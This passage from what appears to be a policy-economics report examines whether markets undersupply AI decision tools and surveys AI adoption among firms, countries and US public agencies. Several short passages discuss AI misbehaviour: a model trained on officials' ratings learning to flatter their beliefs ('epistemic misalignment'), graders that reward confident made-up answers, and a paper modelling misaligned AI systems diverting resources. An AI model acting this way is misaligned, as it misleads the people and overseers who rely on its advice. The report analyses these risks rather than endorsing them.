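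Forethought and 80,000 Hours mostly have cases like the treaty in mind. Like Bostrom, they want protective technologies to arrive before dangerous ones, and they argue that a small speed-up could change which comes first. 80,000 Hours adds that a society that waits might get good decision tools only after artificial general intelligence arrives, when it may be too late for them to help avoid a catastrophe. This reply is good for tools with a deadline but weak for most others. It also requires somebody to guess the deadlines and pick the right tools before the market shows what people want.

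80,000 Hours uses the COVID-19 vaccines to illustrate the danger of waiting. Researchers had proved the underlying mRNA technology in the mid-2000s, but the vaccines didn't arrive until late 2020, almost a year into the pandemic. Companies finished them within months once governments raised the private return by promising to buy hundreds of millions of doses. Markets may respond just as fast to a sudden demand for AI forecasts or treaty verification, but by then the emergency will have begun.

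The objection becomes stronger if early work doesn't last. In its appendices, Forethought considers that a charity's investment might just replace work that companies would have done, so the tool develops no faster. Automation could also make today's work trivial to repeat later, or a new kind of AI could make it useless, as deep learning did to earlier translation software. Forethought answers that the market might take a year or two to adjust, and that a temporary lead can be enough if it comes at a crucial time. It suggests choosing work that companies have little incentive to do, or that will be slow to automate. It also favours investments that should survive a change of model, such as good datasets.

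General-purpose models are another good argument for the market's defenders. Companies develop them for programmers, lawyers and ordinary consumers, and a health agency can then use them without paying for their development. In the example, if a general model could perform most of the outbreak system's tasks, the system's cost might fall from $10 million to $2 million. The builder would then make a profit on its 5 per cent share, and the delay would disappear. Markets have also spread some AI products very widely. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) points to high worldwide use of certain consumer versions, but it also supports new applications for people in places that markets have historically under-served.

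However, cheaper general models haven't filled every gap. In *AI for AI for Epistemics*, Forethought is fairly confident that people could already build several epistemic tools to a high standard with current models, but nobody has done so. It thinks model quality was the main obstacle two years earlier, and that lack of investment in building the tools has since become a bigger one. If that is right, falling technical costs are not enough to get these tools built. Builders may expect to capture too little of the value, may not have thought of the tools, or may doubt that anyone will buy them.

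### Buyers with little to gain

A public agency may leave even a finished tool unused because its own incentives, like the builder's, don't match the benefit to society. A company that makes a better decision keeps part of the gain as profit, but an agency whose better forecasts save hospitals $10 million usually keeps none of the money. Yet politicians and journalists will blame the agency if an experiment with AI fails in public, which is the imbalance Vaintrob described.

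Suppose a health official thinks a new forecasting tool has an 80 per cent chance of working. The public gains $10 million if it works and loses $2 million if it fails, so a trial is worth $7.6 million to the public on average. But the official gets one unit of credit for a success and ten units of blame for a failure. A trial therefore leaves the official 1.2 units worse off on average, and doing nothing is safer. The official would have to be about 91 per cent sure of success before a trial became worth the personal risk.

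Companies also hesitate to adopt new technology. *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002) surveys economic models of when firms adopt, and describes a furnace that was a major breakthrough in steelmaking. Inventors developed it in 1949, but no major American producer adopted it until 1964. Only 12 per cent of US steel capacity used it in 1968, compared with 80 per cent in 1980. In one of the models, a firm keeps collecting evidence until it is confident enough that the technology will be profitable. More risk-averse firms adopt later. Expected price cuts or the announcement of a better version can also delay adoption.

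The last two effects apply well to AI, because the falling costs that encourage companies to build a tool also give buyers a reason to wait. An agency that rents a chatbot by the month loses little by starting now, since it can switch when a better one appears. An agency has more reason to wait if it must first reorganise its records and retrain its staff around a particular system.

Agencies may also wait for one another. In another model that Hoppe describes, the first firm to adopt a technology reveals to the others whether it works, so every firm would rather go second, and there is some chance that nobody ever adopts it. Fifty state health departments could easily end up in this position. Among companies, the profits from being first can outweigh the benefit of waiting. Departments that don't compete for customers lack that incentive, though the survey covers only firms and has no evidence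 on how much slower public bodies are.

Vendors have tried to make it easier for agencies to adopt AI. In August 2025, the US General Services Administration announced agreements under which federal agencies could get ChatGPT or Claude for one dollar. Such offers nearly eliminate the price and may slightly protect officials from criticism for wasting money, but they don't cover the cost of staff time or change who is blamed when a forecast is wrong. Doing nothing may become the riskier choice for officials after an agency visibly misses an epidemic that outsiders using AI saw coming.

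A software company that expects agencies to delay adopting a tool will also expect to capture a smaller share of its value, and may not build it. The agencies then have nothing to try, even though both sides might have gone ahead if each had been sure the other would.

### When the private return is too high

In all these examples the builder gains less than society does, but a builder can also gain more. Hirshleifer (1971) pointed out that people who learn something before everyone else can profit at others' expense, so they may pay for information that has no social use. Until then, economists had mostly worried that inventors do too little research because they can't capture its full value, but Hirshleifer's argument gave a reason they might do too much.

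Suppose a hedge fund's AI works out a day early that a wheat harvest has failed. The fund buys wheat, the price rises, and it makes $20 million. The people who sold to it too cheaply lose $20 million, and the harvest is no bigger. Perhaps the price rise prompts some importers to find other suppliers sooner, which is worth $1 million. If the system cost $10 million, the fund gains $10 million and society is $9 million worse off. In the earlier model, a is 20, or 2,000 per cent, and the market builds the tool before its benefit to society justifies its cost.

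Economists haven't settled how useful such trading is to everyone else. Pavan, Sundaresan and Vives (2026) observe that some policy proposals would subsidise gathering information, because it may be a public good, while others would tax transactions to discourage speculation. They add that the welfare effects of these policies remain largely unexplored. So the wheat example shows what can happen, but it is still uncertain how the private and social gains from financial forecasting usually compare.

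A public health forecast becomes more valuable when the forecaster gives it away, unlike an investment fund's forecast, which depends on secrecy for its value. The public health forecast mainly benefits people who don't fall ill, and most of them will never know that it helped them. A health department might use some of the fund's methods to predict epidemics, but the fund has good reason not to publish them. This contrast is the strongest part of 80,000 Hours' argument that the market will fund forecasting unevenly. Forethought thinks investors are probably already interested in forecasting in general, so the shortage may mostly be of funding for particular questions.

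An AI system that helps companies win legal and commercial disputes can sell very well without doing anyone much good, unless it also helps courts find out who is right. If two companies are fighting over $10 million and each has an even chance of winning, a system that raises one company's chance to 70 per cent is worth $2 million to it, entirely at the other's expense. If both buy the system for $500,000 each, their chances return to even and together they are $1 million poorer. Each still has reason to buy it, because a company that went without while its opponent bought the system would lose $2 million on average.

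A tool for settling the same dispute might save the two companies $2 million in legal fees. The market may supply this kind of tool better than the usual argument about undersupply suggests, since the companies get most of the benefit and could split a fee. But both sides have to trust the tool and agree to use it, and each may wait for the other to suggest it. When outsiders would benefit most from a settlement, as in a war or a dispute over a polluted river, the builder's share of the benefit is likely to be much smaller. Civilians saved by a peace agreement don't pay the builder of the tool that helped negotiate it, whereas an arms manufacturer's customers pay for the advantage they get.

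Two recent papers apply similar reasoning to AI more broadly and conclude that markets may supply too much of it. In *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026), people who rely heavily on AI gradually lose the ability to work through unfamiliar problems. Each user gives this loss some weight, but too little, because everyone benefits from a population that can diagnose new problems. Users therefore adopt more AI than is best for society, although moderate use can still benefit both them and society. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models investors who add AI capacity without considering how their combined expansion changes wages and shared risks. Those changes encourage misaligned AI systems to divert more, so the social return on extra capacity is lower than the private return.

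Both results depend heavily on the models' assumptions, and neither paper measures the size of the gap. The results are compatible with the argument that markets will build too few tools for public health or treaty verification, since a society can have too much of one use of AI and too little of another. But they complicate the worry that public bodies adopt AI too slowly. If companies adopt more AI than is good for society, an agency that adopts less than they do might be closer to the right amount, even while it loses contests against them.

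Economists who study how to steer innovation have mostly focused on jobs. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) summarises work by Daron Acemoglu, who showed in 2023 that externalities and differences in profit margins can systematically bias the direction of innovation. He and Simon Johnson argued that the AI industry's incentives favour replacing workers over helping them. In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) ask which innovations would raise demand for labour and create better-paid work. They find that steering is more valuable where social safety nets are less efficient, but that redistribution becomes the better policy once AI has devalued labour beyond a certain point. Steering would then focus more on human well-being than on productivity. Decision tools could serve that aim, but this research offers little guidance on which ones to build.

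### Quality that buyers can't check

A buyer who can't tell a good tool from a bad one has no reason to pay extra for the good one. A trader who buys short-term price forecasts will know within weeks whether they make money, but a ministry that buys advice on a 30-year energy policy may never know whether different advice would have been better. Sellers then have trouble charging more for a careful system than for one that only sounds careful, and investment goes to qualities buyers can see, such as speed or polished reports.

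Independent tests could help buyers recognise good AI tools, but the market may undersupply the tests as well as the tools. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) models the producers of benchmarks, the standard tests that compare AI systems. A valid benchmark needs experts to write and check the questions, repeated updates, and audits to make sure the answers haven't leaked into training data. Everyone who relies on the results benefits, but the producer captures only a fraction of the value and so invests too little.

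The same difficulty affects how developers train the models. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and AI safety, complains that AI advances fastest where feedback is quick. In a comment on *Good AI epistemics as an offramp from the intelligence explosion*, he argued that current training needs far more data than a human does and compensates by using a lot of it very quickly. AI can therefore become superhuman at games, mathematics and coding, where developers can supply plenty of examples or feedback, while lagging in philosophy and long-term strategy. In an interview for Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, Dai was asked whether this lag is inevitable.

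Much of AI's recent progress in mathematics and code comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes successful approaches more likely. Checking is much slower in other fields. *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science* points out that confirming a scientific theory can take decades or centuries, and that the theory that turns out to be better may make worse predictions at first.

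Automatic grading can also teach models bad habits. A grader that gives no credit for "I don't know" rewards lucky guesses. *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research may be an intermediate training checkpoint*, an essay from August 2026, notes that OpenAI's o3 model made up answers to 33 per cent of a set of factual questions about people, about twice the rate of its predecessor. The essay suggests that training with automatic grading might damage a model's ability to handle questions that have no settled answer, but its author knows of no test that compares versions of a model from before and after each stage of training. The same training also helps models check steps and hold a long argument together, which philosophers and strategists need too. Dai's claim about where AI has improved fastest is therefore well supported, but it is much less clear that better training can't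 close the gap. The essay on which Dai commented proposed collecting more examples of good reasoning about vague questions, or surrounding models with systems that check and debate their answers.

Forethought worries that if developers push ahead without a reliable measure of truth, they could build powerful tools that steer people's thinking away from the truth in ways those people fail to detect, which it calls "epistemic misalignment". A developer might train a policy adviser on officials' ratings. If officials give high marks to confident arguments for what they already believe, training will make the adviser better at producing such arguments, and its ratings will rise as its advice gets worse. This can happen without anyone intending it and without the AI seeking power. Using another AI as the judge may only pass that AI's errors on to the new system.

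Forethought uses "trust lock-in" for a related danger, in which many people come to trust a tool that doesn't deserve it and the tool helps to keep that trust. Someone with a political agenda might disguise a persuasive system as a neutral fact-checker, but Forethought thinks it more likely that a mediocre tool will become popular before better ones exist, then recommend itself over its rivals because of its owner's commercial interests. A one-dollar offer to a government could start this process without any bad intent. Public-spirited developers might hold back until their own tools are excellent, but Forethought warns that this could leave the early advantage to someone less careful.

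There is little direct evidence yet for either danger, and companies have some reasons to avoid both. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect the ability to verify AI's work to become one of the most valuable things a company can own. They argue that computing keeps making work cheaper to automate, while human time and experience limit how cheaply people can check it. They note that the first popular AI products produced chat responses, images and short pieces of code, which a person can check in seconds. As agents take on longer tasks, buyers should pay more for suppliers who can vouch for the results or insure against mistakes.

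That incentive works best if the supplier or buyer bears the losses from mistakes. Catalini and colleagues argue that when the losses fall on others, using unchecked AI output can be privately rational. They also warn that using AI to check AI can create false confidence, because the two systems may miss the same errors. They would treat verification infrastructure as a public good.

The severity of these problems depends on the tool. Forethought considers forecasting one of the easier cases, because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happens and a good record attracts users, although very long-range forecasts still suffer from slow feedback. For tools that track misinformation, its main concern is trust lock-in. Building a good tool of this kind has so far taken editorial judgement and expert knowledge, which responsible organisations tend to have more of, but automation could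 let anyone with enough computing power build a convincing rival. Forethought is most worried about epistemic misalignment in conceptual research, where people are poor judges of whether an explanation has clarified something or only feels satisfying. It fears that people may adopt tools for this research before anyone has a good way to tell whether they help.

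## Who uses AI, and how much: surveys and usage data

Uneven adoption is the best-documented part of the argument. Official surveys cover firms and individuals in most rich countries, and Microsoft estimates AI use worldwide from activity on its own products. These sources all show large gaps between groups, but their estimates of how many people use AI can differ by a factor of two or more.

### Firms and individuals in rich countries

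In 2025, an average of 20 per cent of firms with ten or more employees used AI across the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich countries. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the average was 52 per cent. Both figures come from a summary by WAM (2026), the Emirati state news agency, of the OECD's November 2026 *Digital Economy and Society Outlook*. An OECD (2026) data release in January of that year put the share among small firms at 17.4 per cent.

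The share of all firms using AI rose from 8.7 per cent in 2023 to 14.2 per cent in 2024 and 20.2 per cent in 2025. Adoption gained 6 percentage points in 2025, slightly more than the 5.5 gained in 2024, so firms were not losing interest. The OECD described this as a moderation because the share grew by 42 per cent in 2025, after growing by 63 per cent the year before. Growth slowed in sectors such as information technology and professional services, which already had the most users (Tilo, 2026, *AI adoption matures, but still uneven in OECD firms*). In Sweden, 87.9 per cent of information technology firms already used AI, so few were left to start. Hotels, restaurants and construction companies were catching up from a low base, with growth of around 60 per cent.

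Firms most often used AI for marketing and sales. Business administration and management was another leading use, and Tilo notes that this category includes forecasting, planning and support for strategic decisions. It also includes drafting documents and managing personnel, so the figures don't distinguish a firm that forecasts demand with AI from one that uses it to edit job advertisements. They also don't measure whether a firm's forecasts got better or worse, so they can't show whether anyone makes good decisions.

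Firms that hold back from using AI cite a lack of expertise, the cost of implementation, trouble connecting AI to existing systems, and legal uncertainty. Vaintrob lists very similar obstacles for the US government, which suggests that some of them are common to organisations in general. But these surveys cover only businesses, so they can't show whether the obstacles are worse for public bodies.

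Among individuals, the widest gap in AI use is by age. In 2025, 68 per cent of people aged 16 to 24 in OECD countries used generative AI, compared with 14 per cent of those aged 55 to 74. The gaps by education and by income were each about 21 percentage points, and the gap between men and women was 4 points. Among people with jobs, 41 per cent used generative AI.

Most older people could use a chatbot if they wanted to. WAM reports that internet use among 55- to 74-year-olds rose from 58 per cent in 2015 to 87 per cent in 2025. In the OECD's figures on why older people don't use AI, 43 per cent saw no need for it, 12 per cent lacked the skills and 9 per cent were not aware of it. In this report's terms, they have access to AI but have not adopted it. Cheaper models will do little for people who don't want one, which matters for politics as well as for work.

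### Countries

Microsoft publishes the longest regular series covering both rich and poor countries. It estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) put the share at 27.5 per cent in the Global North, meaning the wealthy industrialised countries, and 15.4 per cent in the Global South. The shares rose to 28.8 and 16.2 per cent in the second quarter, according to Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026).

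Microsoft's data show that growth continued through the first half of 2026, so any flat spell in late 2025 seems not to have lasted. The global share rose from 16.3 per cent in late 2025 to 17.8 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 and 18.8 per cent in the second. The US share rose from 28.3 to 31.3 per cent, and then to 33.0 per cent in figures printed by the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan.

The United States builds most of the leading AI models but ranked only 21st in Microsoft's list of countries by AI use in the first quarter, far behind the United Arab Emirates at 70.1 per cent and Singapore at 63.4. Public attitudes explain less of this than one might expect. The OECD's December 2026 economic outlook, quoted in Common Dreams' *‘A Pretty Doom and Gloom Scenario’*, found that nearly 60 per cent of people in the United States, Britain and Canada were more concerned than enthusiastic about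 AI, compared with 32 per cent in Japan. Yet Britain ranked eighth in Microsoft's list and Japan 48th.

Language seems to matter more. Microsoft reports that ChatGPT use surged in South Korea after the release of GPT-5, which was much better in Korean, and that the country's overall AI adoption rate rose by about five percentage points in the second half of 2025. Adoption in Japan also accelerated as models improved in Japanese. On one widely used test of general knowledge, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 20 percentage points lower in Japanese than in English, while GPT-4o scored 9 points lower. Better models can apparently bring in late adopters quickly when poor quality had held them back.

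A good part of the gap in AI use between countries in the North and South seems to come from differences in internet access, unlike the gap between young and old in rich countries. According to Microsoft's report, 90.1 per cent of people in the North have internet access, compared with 65.7 per cent in the South. Dividing AI users by people online gives about 31 per cent in the North and 23 per cent in the South for early 2026. The North's share is then 1.3 times the South's, compared with 1.8 times when people who are offline are included. This calculation is rough, because the internet figures cover all ages and Microsoft already uses internet access to scale up its estimates.

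### Why the estimates disagree

Narayanan and Kapoor cited a survey from August 2024 in which 40 per cent of US adults used generative AI. More than a year later, Microsoft's estimate for working-age Americans was 28.3 per cent. Use almost certainly didn't decline over that period, so either at least one of the methods must be very inaccurate or the two measure different things.

Two sets of OECD figures differ even more. In the official statistics, 37 per cent of individuals used AI in 2025. The economic outlook of December 2026 draws on a new survey of nearly 70,000 adults in 62 countries, which the OECD developed with Google and the polling company Ipsos. In most OECD and G20 countries, between 60 and 75 per cent of adults surveyed used generative AI at least occasionally, according to Nairametrics' *AI use at work remains below 10% despite global adoption surge* (2026).

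Growth before the newer survey can explain some of the difference, but probably not most of it. The gap between 37 and 60 per cent is 23 percentage points, while Microsoft's figure for the North rose by only 6 points between early 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. A separate estimate from web traffic, in *How people are using GenAI chatbots* (Mollins, Descubes and colleagues, 2026), rose by 10 points during 2025, from 18 to 28 per cent of the population. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from how people were asked and who answered. For example, somebody who has tried a chatbot only once might answer yes when asked about using AI "at least occasionally".

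The choice of respondents can matter even more. In the survey for the OECD's *Empowering SMEs in the Age of AI* (2026), 61 per cent of small and medium-sized firms used at least one application with AI in it, according to the website entnerd, in *OECD Study*. The official figure for small firms was 17.4 per cent. The OECD acknowledges that its sample of just over 2,000 firms in 12 countries was not representative, and the question also covers more software than most people would think of as AI. Neither figure is wrong, but people could choose between them to argue that small firms had caught up or been left behind.

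Nairametrics reports that 88 per cent of Nigerian respondents to a Google and Ipsos survey had used a chatbot. That is higher than the share of people in the Global South who are online at all, so the survey probably reached mostly well-connected Nigerians. Where Microsoft has too little data to estimate the share of a country's working-age adults who use generative AI, it assigns the regional average. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that several countries in sub-Saharan Africa therefore have identical values, which makes their ranks mostly uninformative.

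Changing the denominator can also move a figure by several points. Innovation Post's *AI, per l'OCSE il divario tra grandi imprese e PMI* reports that 16.5 per cent of Italian firms with three or more staff used AI in 2025, compared with 23.2 per cent of those with ten or more. According to Goron's *Ireland rises to third globally for AI adoption*, Microsoft's usage data showed 49.9 per cent of working-age people in Ireland using AI, while a Microsoft survey found 63 per cent of workers using it at work. Both figures could easily be right. If three quarters of working-age people had jobs, 63 per cent of workers would be about 47 per cent of the working-age population, and some students and unemployed people would use AI too.

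Usage data don't depend on what people remember or are willing to admit, but they have gaps. The Straits Times' *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* reports that Microsoft's estimates come mainly from Windows computers and products such as Bing and Copilot, and only partly capture Apple devices. It also says Microsoft lacked consolidated data for Russia, Iran and China. Microsoft's figure for China was 16.4 per cent, but Forsal.pl's *AI dodatkowo pogłębia podział świata na bogatą północ i ubogie południe?* notes that Chinese official statistics had put adoption much higher.

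According to Forsal.pl, Microsoft also counts anyone who visited one of 19 AI tools during the period, whether once or every day. Counting occasional users should raise the estimate, but it is still lower than those from most surveys. This suggests that Microsoft misses many users on devices it has no data from, that people overstate their use, or both.

Mollins and colleagues count visitors to only three websites, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and remove duplicates. They acknowledge that this leaves out AI built into other software, as well as models that a company's own programs call directly. A bank's systems could send a million documents a day to a model without adding one visitor to the count. This is probably the most serious omission for comparing a regulator with the firms it oversees, because the organisations that use AI most deeply may visit chatbot websites least.

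### Breadth and depth

The OECD survey that found up to three quarters of adults using AI occasionally also found that fewer than 10 per cent used it daily for work. In a country where 60 per cent of adults use AI, that would mean fewer than one user in six uses it daily for work. According to The Straits Times' *OECD hikes global growth outlook despite energy shock*, the OECD's chief economist, Stefano Scarpetta, also said that most firms adopting AI had not reorganised their processes around it.

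That fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that organisations change slowly. The OECD estimates that adoption so far could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points to annual productivity growth. It stresses that this is a potential gain, which firms may take time to realise because speeding up one task does little if the next is the bottleneck.

Small firms seem to use AI especially lightly. In the unrepresentative survey of small and medium-sized firms, 76 per cent of those using AI were "AI novices", which relied on simple tools for isolated jobs. WAM reports that firms combining AI with cloud computing and the analysis of large datasets remain concentrated among large companies and in knowledge-intensive sectors. The gap between large and small firms is therefore probably wider in how deeply they use AI than in how many use it, though the OECD has published no single measure of depth by firm size that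 would settle this.

Programmers provide the best evidence of how far heavy AI users can get ahead of other people. GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, recorded 83,000 pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) associated with AI agents in May 2025 and 2.3 million in March 2026, about 28 times as many. Over roughly the same period, the share of the world's working-age people who used generative AI rose from 15.1 to 17.8 per cent, an increase of less than a fifth. These figures are consistent with a widening gap in how heavily people use AI, but pull requests measure output rather than the number of users, and one developer with a team of agents can make hundreds.

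Office work may be moving the same way. Microsoft told investors in October 2026 that daily users of its Copilot assistant had grown more than fivefold, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Sees Enterprise AI Adoption Accelerate as Copilot Usage Grows* (2026). Microsoft sells Copilot, so it has an incentive to choose a flattering statistic, and the number of daily users may still be small if it started small. Even so, daily use is a better measure of how deeply people use AI than most surveys offer.

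None of the main data series on AI adoption records which model people use. CX Network's *Generative AI used by more than one third of people across OECD* notes that the OECD has no data on the specific tools. The OECD therefore counts both a ministry official with a two-year-old chatbot and an analyst running agents on a frontier model as users.

### Whether the gaps are widening

Microsoft subtitled its January 2026 report, *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), "A Widening Digital Divide", and said in its first-quarter report that adoption was growing more than twice as fast in the North as in the South. This is true in percentage points, with a rise of 2.8 in the North and 1.3 in the South. Relative to their starting levels, however, adoption grew by 11 per cent in the North and 9 per cent in the South. In the second quarter, relative growth was slightly faster in the South, at 5.2 per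 cent against 4.7, although the gap in percentage points widened again.

Neither the gap in percentage points nor the ratio of adoption rates quite measures whether a group is falling further behind. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as few non-users remain. Suppose two groups follow the same curve, with one always the same number of years behind. When the leaders reach 10 per cent, the followers might be at 5 per cent. When the leaders reach 50 per cent, the followers are at 33, and when the leaders reach 90, the followers are at 82. The gap grows from 5 points to 17 and then shrinks to 8, while the ratio falls from 1.9 to 1.1, even though the delay stays the same.

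What stays constant in that example is the odds ratio. The odds are the number of users for every non-user, or

p / (1 − p)

where p is the share of the group that uses AI. On the standard S-curve, called the logistic curve, the odds grow at a constant rate r, so with a delay of L years the leaders' odds are always

e^(rL)

times the followers' odds. If this number rises, the followers are falling behind by more than a fixed delay would predict. The table applies all three measures to Microsoft's figures.

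| Period | North | South | Gap in points | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 | 1.97 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 | 2.00 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 | 2.08 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 | 2.09 |

The gap in percentage points grew by more than a quarter in about a year, while the ratio hardly changed. The odds ratio rose by 6 per cent, so the South seems to be falling behind slightly faster than a constant delay would imply. The rise is about the same assuming each region's curve levels off at the share of people who are online instead of at 100 per cent. But this is a small change in a short series of rough estimates, and the switch from half-years to quarters may have affected it, since a shorter period should include fewer occasional users. The odds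 ratio is therefore evidence of a slight widening at most.

The three measures show a different pattern for firms. OECD's *AI adoption by small and medium‑sized enterprises* (2025) put AI use at 40 per cent of large firms and 11.9 per cent of small ones, apparently for 2024. The 2025 figures were 52.0 and 17.4 per cent. The gap widened from 28 to 35 percentage points, while the ratio fell from 3.4 to 3.0. The odds ratio went from 4.9 to 5.1, almost no change after allowing for rounding. Headlines could cite these numbers to say either that the gap is widening or that small firms are catching up, but the simplest reading is that small firms are following large ones with a steady lag.

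If small and large firms are on the same curve, small firms are about three and a half years behind. By the same method, the South is two to three years behind the North. These delays differ from the adoption lag in the earlier arithmetic, because a small firm that starts late can still use a current model. But it will have missed three and a half years of learning how to use AI.

The OECD expects the divide between firms to persist. It projects that uptake among large firms in 2030 could be nearly 80 per cent higher than the average for all firms, down from about 157 per cent higher in 2025. The gap in percentage points will depend on how far adoption has spread by then. If the average keeps rising by 6 points a year, it will be about 50 per cent in 2030 and large firms will be at about 90 per cent, a gap of 40 points compared with 32 in 2025.

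All of these tests count users, and differences in how deeply they use AI could follow another trend. Suppose a quarter of the large firms that used AI in 2025 had built it into whole processes, but only a twentieth of the small ones had. Then 13 per cent of all large firms and less than 1 per cent of all small firms would be deep users, a ratio of about 15, compared with 3 for any use. Small firms could keep catching up in the official statistics for years while the ratio for deep use grew.

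## How far public institutions have got: inventories, audits and trials

Business surveys leave out government, so the evidence on public bodies comes from polls of their staff, audits, and the lists of AI projects that most US federal agencies must publish. Parts of the case Vaintrob made from such evidence in April 2025 are already out of date. Public employees now use AI about as often as private ones, but agencies have been slower to build it into their work, and few have tested whether it improves their decisions.

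### Public and private employees

Vaintrob cited surveys in which public-sector professionals reported using AI less than most Americans did, but Gallup's polls suggest that this gap has nearly closed. According to Smart Cities Dive, the share of US public employees who used AI at least a few times a year rose from 17 per cent in the second quarter of 2023 to 43 per cent in the fourth quarter of 2025. Semafor's *More employees using AI, survey finds* (2026) reports a private-sector share of 41 per cent for that final quarter. Frequent use was slightly more common among private employees (about 25 per cent) than among public employees (about 21 per cent).

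These differences are too small to rely on heavily. The Independent's *Americans are embracing AI in the workplace at remarkable speed* describes a Gallup survey from the same autumn in which nearly half of all workers used AI at least a few times a year, more than either sector's figure. Results from other polls differ by far more. In a Hoover Institution survey of over a thousand civil servants in 12 US states, only one in four used generative AI for work. In the Center for Data Innovation's *Over 70% of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI* (2026), which Google sponsored, only 18 per cent of the 3,335 public servants surveyed in ten countries thought their governments used AI effectively.

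The training organisation InnovateUS found that 51 per cent of public workers who took its course had never used generative AI before, according to *51% of Public Workers New to AI, InnovateUS Reports* (Blake, 2026). The figure is based on more than 106,000 responses, but people who sign up for AI training may well have less experience than their colleagues.

Public bodies could be behind even if the two sectors have the same average, because the private sector employs more cooks, drivers and shop assistants, who have less use for a chatbot. Suppose half of private employees work at desks, and that 40 per cent of them use AI frequently and 10 per cent of the rest do. That gives Gallup's private average of 25 per cent. If 65 per cent of public employees worked at desks and the same rates applied, the public average would be about 30 per cent. The actual figure of 21 per cent would mean that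 only about 27 per cent of public desk workers used AI frequently, compared with 40 per cent of private ones.

The shares of desk workers in this example are invented, but the direction of the result is probably right. Gallup finds that government workers use AI less than workers in desk-based industries, and that the type of role matters at least as much as the sector. Organization size also supports this, because large firms use AI much more than small ones and most federal employees work for agencies as big as the largest firms.

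Public bodies are therefore probably modestly behind private employers that are similar in size and do similar work. They are much further behind technology firms. Around six in ten technology workers used AI frequently in late 2025, nearly three times the public-sector share, and 40 per cent of finance workers did. For regulators, these industry figures matter more than the private average, because a banking supervisor deals with banks and an AI regulator deals with AI companies.

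In Gallup's poll, private-sector employees were also more likely than public-sector employees to say their organisation had a clear AI strategy (53 per cent compared with 37 per cent). All these figures go out of date quickly. By August 2026, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 32 per cent of all US employees were using AI at least a few times a week.

### What federal agencies have listed

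The first Trump administration ordered agencies to list their AI "use cases", the specific jobs for which they use AI or plan to. In 2023, 21 agencies listed 710 of them, by Brookings' count. In 2025, 41 agencies listed more than 3,600, which was 69 per cent more than in 2024. Generative AI grew even faster from a tiny base. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) found that such use cases rose from 32 to 282 across 11 agencies between 2023 and 2024. (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress.)

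Five large agencies accounted for over half of the listed use cases in each of the three years. The table shows how Brookings' figures vary with agency size.

| Agency size | Agencies listing AI in 2025 | Average use cases in 2024 | Average use cases in 2025 | Share of 2025 total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large (more than 15,000 staff) | 13 | 114 | 211 | 76% |
| Midsize (1,000 to 14,999) | 17 | 32 | 48 | 22% |
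| Small (under 1,000) | 11 | 4 | 5 | 2% |

The average number of use cases rose by 85 per cent in large agencies and by 50 per cent in midsize ones, so the large agencies pulled further ahead. But they also have far more staff. The Department of Veterans Affairs listed about 370 use cases for over 400,000 employees, or less than one per thousand, while an average small agency has more than five per thousand. Staff at small agencies don't necessarily use AI more, since a single system at Veterans Affairs may serve thousands of clinicians. Because use cases are projects, counting them is a poor way to measure how many officials use AI or how much it helps them.

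The count is also rough. Some agencies listed ordinary statistical programming languages or entered the same tool several times for different offices. Clearer reporting instructions probably account for part of the growth. But agencies may leave out research and national security uses, and the lists exclude AI that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, deployed in 2025.

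A listed AI use case may not be in operation, as the Small Business Administration shows. The agency had used machine learning since at least 2021, when it deployed a tool against fraud in pandemic loans, but it published its first inventory only in March 2026. An internal list from 2024 had 21 use cases. Officials told GAO that by March 2025 each had been shut down or paused, or had never been deployed, according to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*.

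Across the government, nearly 60 per cent of the use cases with a known status in 2025 were pilots or at an earlier stage. If those with an unknown status are similar, only about 1,500 of the 3,600 use cases were in regular operation.

Agencies marked only 445 use cases, or 12.3 per cent, as "high-impact", meaning that AI output is a principal basis for a decision with serious effects on people. The Biden administration's definition was wider and covered AI that "significantly influenced" such outcomes. After the change, agencies downgraded 32 of the use cases that Brookings could match between years, including nine for law enforcement at the Justice Department. An official who sees an AI ranking of threats before choosing which to investigate may rely on it heavily, even if the agency doesn't consider it the principal basis for the choice.

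For more than 85 per cent of the high-impact systems in operation, agencies left out some of the required information about how they were limiting the risks. They may have done the testing without reporting it, but outsiders can't tell whether they did.

Hiring data are less encouraging than the inventories. Vaintrob reported that private job listings were four times as likely as public ones to be related to AI, and that the gap was widening. Brookings did not compare federal hiring with private hiring, but it found that AI appeared in about 8 per cent of federal technical listings in 2024, up from none in 2016. The number of AI listings then fell as the second Trump administration cut the workforce. Only 160 full-time listings explicitly required AI expertise between the start of 2025 and Brookings' report in April 2026. The cuts may also have removed many of the experts hired in 2024, because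 employees on probation are easier to dismiss.

### Civilian and military adoption

The inventories seem to contradict Vaintrob's figure of 70 to 90 per cent for the Defense Department's share of federal AI contracts. Defense doesn't have to publish an inventory, but GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that officials told auditors the department had 378 use cases in February 2026. That is about a tenth of the number that civilian agencies had listed a few months earlier.

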